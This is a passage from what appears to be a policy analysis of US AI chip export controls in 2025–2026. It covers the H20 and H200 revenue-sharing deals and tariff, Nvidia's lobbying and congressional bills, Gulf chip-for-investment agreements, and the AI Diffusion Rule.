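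Their framework therefore cannot settle whether private ownership weakens coercion. They allow some of their "firms" to be state-owned, and domestic firms, like foreign ones, must find the hegemon's deal worth accepting. In another extension, the government controls its firms directly. But the framework does give one reason why ownership might matter less than it seems. The hegemon aims to maximise the welfare of its own citizens, who own its companies and receive their profits, so it would count a company's losses as a national cost even if the company never lobbied. Under public ownership, taxpayers would bear the loss instead.

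Maggiori (2026) has since applied the framework to American pressure on ASML. In this version, the United States demands that ASML stop selling to Chinese customers and threatens to use the foreign direct product rule if it refuses. ASML gives in if the rule would cost it more than the lost sales, which it probably would have, because the company depends heavily on American technology. Carrying out the threat would also have cost the United States unusually little, because most of the lost revenue would have belonged to a Dutch company.

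### Fifteen percent of H20 sales

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license chip sales to China that it had been blocking, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The deals covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The government did not publish a regulation on how the companies would pay, and Nvidia told investors only that officials expected to receive the money.

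Lawyers quickly pointed to a constitutional problem. The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this clause to a charge that exporters paid for the upkeep of harbours. The government called the charge a fee for a service, but the court held that it was a tax because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on how much the exporter used the harbour. A payment of 15 percent of revenue also depends on value, and Nvidia would receive no obvious service in return. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids the government to charge a fee for handling a licence application.

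The companies could not sell the chips without a licence, so it is not very convincing to defend the deal as a contract they agreed to rather than a tax. They were the obvious parties to challenge it in court, but they had little reason to, since keeping 85 percent of the revenue was better than losing the sale.

The arrangement brought in little money. By November 2025 Nvidia had earned about $50 million from H20 sales under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library. The government's share would have been $7.5 million. Nvidia's finance chief called H20 sales "insignificant" in the quarter to October, in remarks that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Even with the American licences in place, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

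### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced a similar deal for the H200, a much more powerful chip, with a payment of 25 percent. This time the administration used a tariff to collect the money. The payment depends on how two measures that took effect on 15 January 2026 work together.

One was the BIS rule that introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that case-by-case review applies only to chips shipped from the United States. An application to ship the same chips directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of refusal. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample in the United States before export.

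The other measure was a proclamation by Trump that put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. He issued it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and have them tested before sending them to China.

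The tariff applies to very little else. According to another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), it covers chips in two narrow performance ranges, which fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Imports for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and public agencies are exempt. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules that out for this tariff. Pillsbury concludes that in practice the tariff seems to fall on chips meant for China.

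It may be possible to avoid the payment. US customs law allows some goods to enter duty-free for testing if they leave again within a set time, and Pillsbury thinks this might apply to the chips. A chip that met the BIS limits but fell outside both tariff ranges would not be subject to the tariff. The tariff is based on the value of the chips at import, so it could be more or less than 25 percent of what the Chinese customer pays.

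A tariff is easier to defend under the Constitution than a share of export revenue, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. But a simple reading of the export clause doesn't settle whether this tariff is really an export tax. A challenger could argue that it is, because the government requires the chips to enter the country and exempts nearly all those that stay.

The rule sets many conditions besides limiting volume and protecting American customers' supply. The exporter must show that the chip is already on sale in the United States, describe the buyer's physical security and identify certain foreign companies that intend to use the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys the chips must not pass the weights of an AI model (the numbers that store what the model has learned) to an unapproved user. John Molenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned BIS in January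 that a worldwide shortage of memory chips could make the supply conditions hard to meet. A shortage can therefore lead officials to refuse exports that the company would otherwise be free to make.

The Chinese government limited sales more than these conditions did. Covington reported in January that Beijing had told several companies it would not approve H200 imports, except in special cases such as university research. In its August filing, Nvidia said it held American licences for small amounts but had been unable to sell all the chips they covered because of Chinese restrictions. In November it again left data-centre compute sales to China out of its forecast, according to secwatch.observer.

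### Does a share of the revenue make Washington less willing to stop sales?

A government that takes a share of sales loses money when it stops them. Critics of the two deals worry that this will make officials reluctant to tighten controls. At 2026 levels the effect must be tiny, because even if H200 sales to China reached $20 billion a year, a 25 percent payment would bring in $5 billion, or about 0.1 percent of federal revenue.

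The nuclear record is also a reason for caution about this argument, because ERDA favoured strong pressure on South Korea in 1975 even though it stood to lose sales. But no president had presented those sales as a good deal for taxpayers. An administration that has advertised a payment may be embarrassed to give it up, whatever the amount.

It is unclear whether Chinese customers or Nvidia's shareholders would pay the tariff, since that depends on whether Nvidia would raise its price to cover it. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon can gain by charging foreigners but not by taking money from its own companies, which only moves wealth around within the country. A payment from Nvidia's profits would therefore do little for the United States as a whole, though the Treasury might still welcome it.

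The deals may affect American threats more through what they suggest about Washington's motives. Officials had defended the controls as necessary for national security and then allowed sales in return for money. Another government could reasonably conclude that a ban is negotiable. That might lower its estimate of p, or encourage it to offer money instead of changing the policy Washington objects to. Gulf governments have already combined requests for chips with large investment pledges.

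### From China to partners

The evidence about lost revenue comes almost entirely from China. American officials were willing to impose large losses on Nvidia, since they tightened controls in 2022, 2023 and 2025 despite the company's objections. It is less clear why they later relaxed them. Revenue may have been one reason, but China also restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and few partners could retaliate on that scale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to negotiations over those exports.

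Washington has not cut a major ally off from AI chips, so we can only infer what would happen if it did. Officials have a weaker security reason to stop sales to Japan or Germany than to China, so they might take a company's complaint more seriously. But the company might also have less reason to complain, because one partner usually buys much less than China did, and other customers would probably take the chips that partner would have bought while the shortage lasts.

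The effect of a threat also depends on how partners obtain their compute. If Washington stopped chip sales to companies based in Germany but let American hyperscalers keep importing chips for their German data centres, Nvidia might lose very little, because German customers could rent from Microsoft instead of buying their own chips. The German government would lose control over its computing, while American companies would keep most of the revenue. Carrying out such a threat would cost American companies little, but it would also do less harm to a partner that cared mainly about having enough compute.

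## How companies shape the rules

A partner deciding whether to believe an American threat has to judge how much officials listen to the company that would lose the sale. That is hard to tell from outside because companies reach officials in several ways, and only registered lobbying leaves a detailed public record.

### Lobbyists, trade associations and dinners

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in mid-2022. It spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, an analysis of the filings by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Some of Nvidia's customers spent far more in 2025. Microsoft reported $10.1 million and Alphabet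 $16.6 million, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $17.9 million for Amazon.

The filings don't show what a company spent on any one bill. Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces, gives a single total of $1.46 million for lobbying on export controls, chip tracking, the annual defence bill, quantum computing, energy and several other subjects.

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can present one company's wishes as the view of a whole industry. According to the December 2026 CBS News article *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's sales to China. Teter was a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying.

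The $10.5 million probably overstates what Nvidia itself paid, because an association also spends its other members' money. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found $4.97 million from Nvidia's own team in 2025 but could not trace about $3.7 million of the CBS total. Even the full amount is tiny for Nvidia, which took in that much revenue about every fifteen minutes in the summer of 2026.

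Direct access to senior officials costs less and may matter more. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The filings give little detail about such contact. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a company does not have to register as a lobbyist.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had direct access to the president. In April 2025 he attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club, and the White House then dropped its plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). But within a week Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, so the dinner delayed the restriction by a few days at most. The administration reversed itself again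 in July, but it was also bargaining with China over rare earths at the time, so that decision is weak evidence of Huang's influence.

In 2025 Nvidia also publicly attacked proposed limits on sales to China as the work of "A.I. doomers", though Republicans had proposed them (*Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*). In August 2026 it formed a political action committee, which collects donations from employees and gives them to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

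### The argument that sales create dependence

Nvidia's main argument is that selling its chips widely preserves more American influence than refusing to sell them, as well as bringing in profit. In its account, a foreign developer who buys the chips learns to program them with CUDA, spends years writing software for them and then buys the next generation. If Washington forbids the sale, the developer's money goes to a rival such as Huawei, which can spend it on better chips and software and then compete with American companies in other countries.

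Some officials have adopted the argument. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The argument also has support outside the industry's lobby groups. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* predicted that new limits would strengthen China's own chipmakers.

The history of nuclear fuel partly supports the argument that selling to foreign customers holds back rival suppliers. Cheap American fuel helped stall a joint European enrichment plant in the 1950s, and European plants gained customers after the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking orders in 1974. But chips, unlike fuel, keep working after deliveries end, so a customer with plenty of them can use them while it looks for another supplier.

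Dependence also gives Washington no leverage if customers think it will never cut them off. In the previous section's model, wider sales raise D, the partner's loss from a cut-off. But they also raise the company's loss, which may lower p, the chance that Washington carries out its threat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that D rises from $20 billion to $30 billion while p falls from 0.6 to 0.25. The partner's expected loss from refusing falls from $12 billion to $7.5 billion. If giving in costs it $8 billion, it now refuses, so Washington has less leverage even though the partner depends more on American chips. If p fell only to 0.5, the expected loss would rise to $15 billion, and the wider sales would have strengthened the threat.

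Critics also dispute that refusing to sell chips to China has built a strong competitor. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than American ones and falling further behind, in significant part because of export controls. This is good evidence against the claim that controls have already failed, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, the period Nvidia's argument is about.

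Others think the dependence argument misses the purpose of the controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose criticism of the January 2026 rule Lawfare summarises, argues that no policy can both allow large chip sales to China and protect national security. He would ban them all. To people who want to deny China computing power, possible influence over a Chinese buyer later is worth less than the computing power the buyer gets now.

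Beijing's behaviour weakens Nvidia's case further, since Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed it. A government determined to replace a supplier will probably try whether or not the supplier keeps selling. The argument is more persuasive when applied to partner countries. Most of them have no plan to give up American chips, but a long interruption in supply might lead them to make one. The industry made the same point against worldwide licensing.

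### American buyers first

The dispute over the GAIN AI Act of 2025 was about who should get scarce chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted the Act, and its supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often add measures to it that might not pass alone.

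The proposal became narrower during 2025. The September version would have required chip companies to put American buyers ahead of foreign-owned ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Its supporters spoke of putting American companies ahead of the rest of the world. By December, the proposal would have required companies to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

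That change mattered a great deal to partners. Under the broader version, a Japanese or German company could have had to wait behind American buyers for as long as the shortage lasted, whatever its government did for Washington. American diplomats would have had little to offer a cooperative partner. Nvidia's opposition to the bill therefore served partners' interests as well as its own.

Supporters argued that the shortage made the bill necessary. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use for its own research and growth, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*. Nvidia replied that it did not make American customers wait to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

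*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which Nvidia opposed. They buy huge numbers of chips for their data centres, so a rule that gave American buyers priority would have helped them. The AI developer Anthropic also supported the bill.

The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill in October. White House officials then urged members of Congress to reject it, according to Parameter's *White House Opposes Bill Limiting China Chip Exports*. In early December, negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text. Less than a week later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

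Nvidia's victory was only partial, because the conditions that BIS attached to H200 licences in January 2026 to protect American customers' supply came close to what the narrower bill had required. However, BIS can change its rule at any time without Congress's approval, and Nvidia could hope to persuade officials to do so.

### The defence bill for 2027

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to Trump's decision on the H200 with the AI Overwatch Act, and his committee scheduled a vote for 21 January despite opposition from the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). The committee approved the act, and in July the Senate's leaders on defence added it and two other measures to their version of the defence bill.

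Negotiators had changed all three by December 2026. The table compares the December terms with earlier versions. It is based on Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

| Bill | What it would do | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equals to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | The ban was originally for at least two years |
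| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | The 2025 version required technology that verifies a chip's location |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give partners 150 days to align their export controls | A ban on servicing restricted machines in China became a requirement for American permission |

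The AI Overwatch Act would cost Nvidia little at first, because the administration already kept Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H200, out of China. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) describes the act's ban on Blackwell sales to China as writing existing controls into law. Under the act, the president could no longer lift those controls in a trade deal.

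The same article compares Congress's proposed review of licences to its review of arms sales. If the procedure is similar, it may be weaker than it sounds, because both chambers have to pass a resolution to stop an arms sale, the president can veto it, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. A notice period, like the one the Export-Import Bank promised lawmakers before the Korean reactor loan in 1975, would still give them time to raise objections.

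A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to smuggling, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The act would affect countries well beyond China, because smugglers usually buy chips in other countries first. The US government would also learn more about where its partners' chips are.

Only the MATCH Act would directly coerce partners. Its 150-day deadline would put into law the kind of pressure that the Biden administration applied privately to the Dutch government. A president who values the alliance can choose not to carry out a private threat but would have less room to back down from a statute, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would have more reason to take the deadline seriously.

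Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could have gradually disabled machines that Chinese factories already owned. Under the softer rule, ASML would need Washington's permission to service restricted machines, so it might keep some of its Chinese business. The company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. It isn't clear whether ASML, the Dutch government or doubts within Congress brought about the change. But the softer rule may be more useful for coercion than an outright ban, because officials who can grant or refuse permission can offer the Dutch something in return for cooperation.

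### The Nvidia scandal

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report from July, found significant opposition in the technology industry to each of the three bills. By late August the White House also opposed them, while three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in the final text (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to get the provisions removed or softened (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

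Nvidia has used its access to the White House to influence American export rules. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of the company's H20 chip to China. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that export licences would be granted. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other restricted countries. Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill that December.

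House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The administration still resisted, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insisted in an interview that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

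Nvidia tried to show that it could police itself. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, points out that the company announced its new measures, including the tracking software for neoclouds outside the United States, on 30 November, just before Huang was due to testify in Congress. The tracking resembles part of what the Chip Security Act would require, but because the programme is voluntary, Nvidia decides which customers to cover and can change its mind.

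Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. Shortly afterwards he opened a televised hearing. Banks used it to accuse Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat his 2025 bill, and asked Huang why he now seemed to favour it. Huang said he did not recall the remark Banks had in mind. Nvidia reported spending about $5 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025.

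As of 5 December 2026, the three bills were not law. Congressional leaders expected to release the final defence bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it or Congress override his veto. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain.

### Companies on different sides

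AI companies take different positions on export controls because they make money in different ways. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, so they want to be allowed to sell to as many customers as possible. They have particular reason to dislike a ban that covers American chips but leaves Huawei free to sell.

Hyperscalers gain when foreign competitors have to wait for chips, which explains Amazon's and Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act. But limits on remote access may hurt hyperscalers, because such limits can stop them from renting computing power to Chinese customers in Singapore or Malaysia. As Google sells more of its own chips to other companies, its interests will probably move closer to Nvidia's.

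AI developers need computing power, and so do their Chinese competitors. Anthropic has publicly argued for strict controls on national security grounds, and it would also benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. It spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, while Nvidia spent $1.25 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The filings do not show how much of either sum went toward lobbying about chips.

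Makers of chip equipment have competing interests in export controls. The American controls of 2022 left foreign competitors free to sell some machines that American companies such as Lam Research could not. The MATCH Act would reduce that disadvantage by pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt the same limits. An American toolmaker could therefore support the act because it would restrict foreign competitors, and ASML, which is Dutch, would oppose it for the same reason.

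Some AI companies share lobbying firms. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, and 31 of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

These divisions give officials more freedom than they would have against a united industry. A president who wants to restrict chip sales can usually find a large American company that would benefit. In 2025, chip sellers and buyers fought in Congress over who should be supplied first, and foreign partners waiting for chips had no vote there. The AEC had settled the equivalent question for nuclear fuel by itself in 1974.

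### What did the lobbying achieve?

Nvidia and the White House both wanted the GAIN AI Act defeated. The White House had its own reasons, since Trump was negotiating with China and would not have welcomed a law that limited what he could offer. The defeat is often described as Nvidia's victory, but nobody can tell from the outcome whether the company persuaded the administration or simply agreed with it.

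Nvidia's single overriding concern and direct access to the president probably mattered more than its lobbying budget. Amazon and Microsoft together spent more than five times as much on lobbying in 2025 as Nvidia did, but the bill they were reported to support failed. They may not have pushed hard for it, since they had many other subjects to lobby on.

Despite that access, Congress moved in 2026 towards restrictions that both Nvidia and the White House had opposed. The three bills were already in the Senate's text in July, before the scandal. The GAIN AI Act had also reached the Senate's text, but negotiators removed it. The three bills survived negotiations, and the scandal is the most obvious reason, though Congress had also had another year to grow impatient with the administration's sales to China.

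The companies avoided some losses. The ban on Blackwell sales became shorter, the Chip Security Act was changed to allow inventory monitoring, and ASML may keep some of its service business. Nvidia did not expect to receive the revenue that the 18-month ban threatened. Congress might have found it harder to pass a law that immediately cost American companies tens of billions of dollars.

Nvidia could expect more sympathy in Congress if the dispute were over chips for Germany or Japan. The lawmakers who defeated it in 2026 wanted to weaken a rival, and many of them would see no point in denying chips to an ally. The ally's embassy might also help the company. But if the president wanted to cut off an ally, he could order it through BIS without a new law, and Nvidia's best way to stop him would be the same personal access that failed to prevent the H20 restrictions in April 2025.

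## Chips in exchange for concessions from partners

The United States has made friendly governments wait for AI chips and asked for concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates has faced this the longest. Since 2023, companies have needed an American licence to send advanced chips there or to Saudi Arabia, because officials feared the chips would end up in China.

### G42 and its Chinese equipment

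G42 is the Emirates' leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so officials who bargained with G42 were more or less bargaining with the Emirati government. The company used Huawei hardware, and American officials suspected it of ties to blacklisted Chinese companies.

In 2023 G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department to reduce its presence in China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the company's Chinese connections. He and other lawmakers wanted an investigation, according to *Microsoft expands G42 partnership with $1.5 billion investment*. If it had gone badly, G42 could have lost its access to American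 technology.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Bloomberg (2024) reported that G42 had first negotiated a deal with the US government, in which it agreed to divest from China and switch to American technology. G42 also reportedly agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its AI systems.

Washington's demand was about security, and the promise it got covered more than the chips. Microsoft got a minority stake in G42, a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, and a customer that would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. G42 got Microsoft's investment and a better chance of obtaining American chips. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that officials welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

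Microsoft helped American diplomacy by offering G42, which was giving up its Chinese supplier, a $1.5 billion investment and data centres. BIS can permit a sale, but it has neither of these to offer. Microsoft also took on part of the job of making sure G42 kept its commitments. The main document is called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but Microsoft (2024) describes it as an agreement between itself and G42, which the two companies developed in close consultation with both governments. In the nuclear trade, governments made promises of this kind to each other.

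A weakness of that arrangement is that if G42 broke its promise, Microsoft might be the first to know and would then have to report a company it partly owned. There is little public evidence about how thoroughly G42 removed the Chinese equipment.

The chips given in return came slowly and went mainly to Microsoft. The Biden administration issued some licences for the Emirates towards the end of its term, and Microsoft later said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there.

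### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and signed a much larger deal. The two governments planned a data centre campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The US Commerce Department said G42 would build the campus, which would house American hyperscalers. OpenAI was to be an important early tenant.

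According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology from diversion. The security promise was vaguer, at least in public, than the investment promise, which set a minimum for the data centres' size and power.

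*US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that the US administration had once planned to approve up to about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the Emirates, but later raised this to 500,000, a fifth of them for G42. Some American officials thought that the United States had not received enough in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the agreement lacked detailed security conditions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to such worries by pointing out that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the chips.

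It is also unclear how much of a concession the investment was. The Emirates had already promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, without naming specific projects. The White House presented Emirati investment as something Trump had secured, but the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) treats it partly as something the Emirates wanted help with. Under the framework, the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. This was valuable to the Emirates because foreign investors in sensitive American industries often face a long security review.

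### Five months of waiting

Nearly five months after the agreement, Nvidia was still waiting to deliver most of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tied the export approvals to investments the Emirates had promised but not yet made, according to investingLive's *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025), a summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Worries about the country's links to China added to the delay, which frustrated Jensen Huang, Sacks and some Emirati officials.

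The first licences under the agreement, made public in October, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, none of them for G42. An American official told Bloomberg that the licences followed concrete Emirati plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. The Emirates was to match its chip shipments dollar for dollar, and further licences would depend partly on how its investments progressed.

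Here the condition was mostly about money, and Washington enforced it against the wishes of Nvidia's chief executive and the president's AI adviser. This suggests that even a private seller with good access cannot always get its shipments released. But the hold was only partial, as Microsoft says it received its licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips, based on stricter technology safeguards.

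The matching rule was probably easy for the Emirates to meet. At an assumed price of $50,000 a chip, 500,000 chips a year would cost $25 billion. The March pledge averaged $140 billion a year, so the Emirates could match the full cost with less than a fifth of that amount. The official who described the arrangement would not give the value of either the chips or the investments, so nobody outside the two governments can check whether the two values matched.

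While Washington was demanding Emirati capital for American data centres, Microsoft was sending capital to the Emirates to build data centres there. The company said its licences would allow it to spend $7.9 billion in the country over four years, Middle East Eye reported. Smith stressed that this was not money raised in the Emirates: "It's money we're spending in the UAE."

### G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025 the administration approved direct chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and the Saudi state-backed AI company Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Officials did not publish those requirements, and the people who spoke to Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis'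 Humain* would not describe them.

The formal conditions were therefore about security, but both governments also talked about investment around the time of the approvals. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington, moved directly from the approval to his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that, a day before the approval, the Saudi crown prince had raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The new figure is close to the Saudi economy's annual output, so it would be unwise to treat it as a budget.

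Washington approved far fewer chips than the buyers wanted. G42's share of the May agreement would have been about 100,000 chips a year, nearly three times its first allocation. Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The first batch let both companies start building, while Washington held back most of the chips as an incentive for them to behave well.

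American companies stood to gain in several ways. Nvidia would sell the chips, and G42 (2025) said the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster it was building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Humain announced a separate joint venture with AMD and Cisco. A company that both sells to a project and rents space in it has two reasons to want the licences to continue.

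The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "Compute Diplomacy" and predicts that the approvals will serve as a precedent. The approvals for the Emirates were soon out of date.

### Licence-free chips for the Emirates

The BIS rule of July 2026 exempted the Emirati government, G42 and some American companies from chip licences. It also moved the Emirates into a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other close allies, that have easier access to sensitive goods. Freifeld (2026) points out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates is the only member of this group outside the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get the same status.

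The Federal Register notice gives military reasons first, citing the Emirates' long cooperation against Iran and their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It then cites trade and investment. If Washington is exchanging chips for investment, it does not seem to measure the investment very carefully. The notice values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, while the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. The larger figure may include pledges or shares in American companies, but the notice does not explain it.

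The new rule gave up a good deal of leverage. Under the old system, the Commerce Department could delay each shipment while it waited for the Emirates to invest, as Lutnick had done. A former department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate internally about chips for companies like G42. Several departments review an ordinary licence, but the Commerce secretary decides within 30 days on another company's request to join the Emirati list, and has to consult only the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

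Washington kept one strong condition, which is that G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 must "become U.S. companies" before their approvals expire in April 2027, or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define that phrase. Moving the headquarters might be enough, or BIS might expect American owners. Either way, the demand is mainly about legal authority, because if G42 became American, US officials could give orders to the buyer of the chips as well as the seller.

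The rule also promised favourable treatment for licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company that has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision corrupt. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to make a $2 billion investment. Warren also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprinted CNBC article, finds no evidence in the rule that these dealings influenced it. Even so, the dealings make it harder for other governments to tell what they would have to offer to get the same terms.

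### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to replace individual bargains with published terms for the whole world. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before Trump took office. It sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
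| Second | Most of the world, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A national cap of roughly 50,000 H100 chips in total up to the end of 2027 |
| Third | China, Russia and about 20 others, mostly under American arms embargoes | In effect none |

The cap had several exemptions. A buyer in the second tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance, which was enough for most universities and hospitals. A trusted company based in the second tier could apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027.

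Companies from first-tier countries could apply for permission to build data centres across the second tier without a separate licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. These terms suited Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already had enormous data centres there, better than they suited a small cloud company from India.

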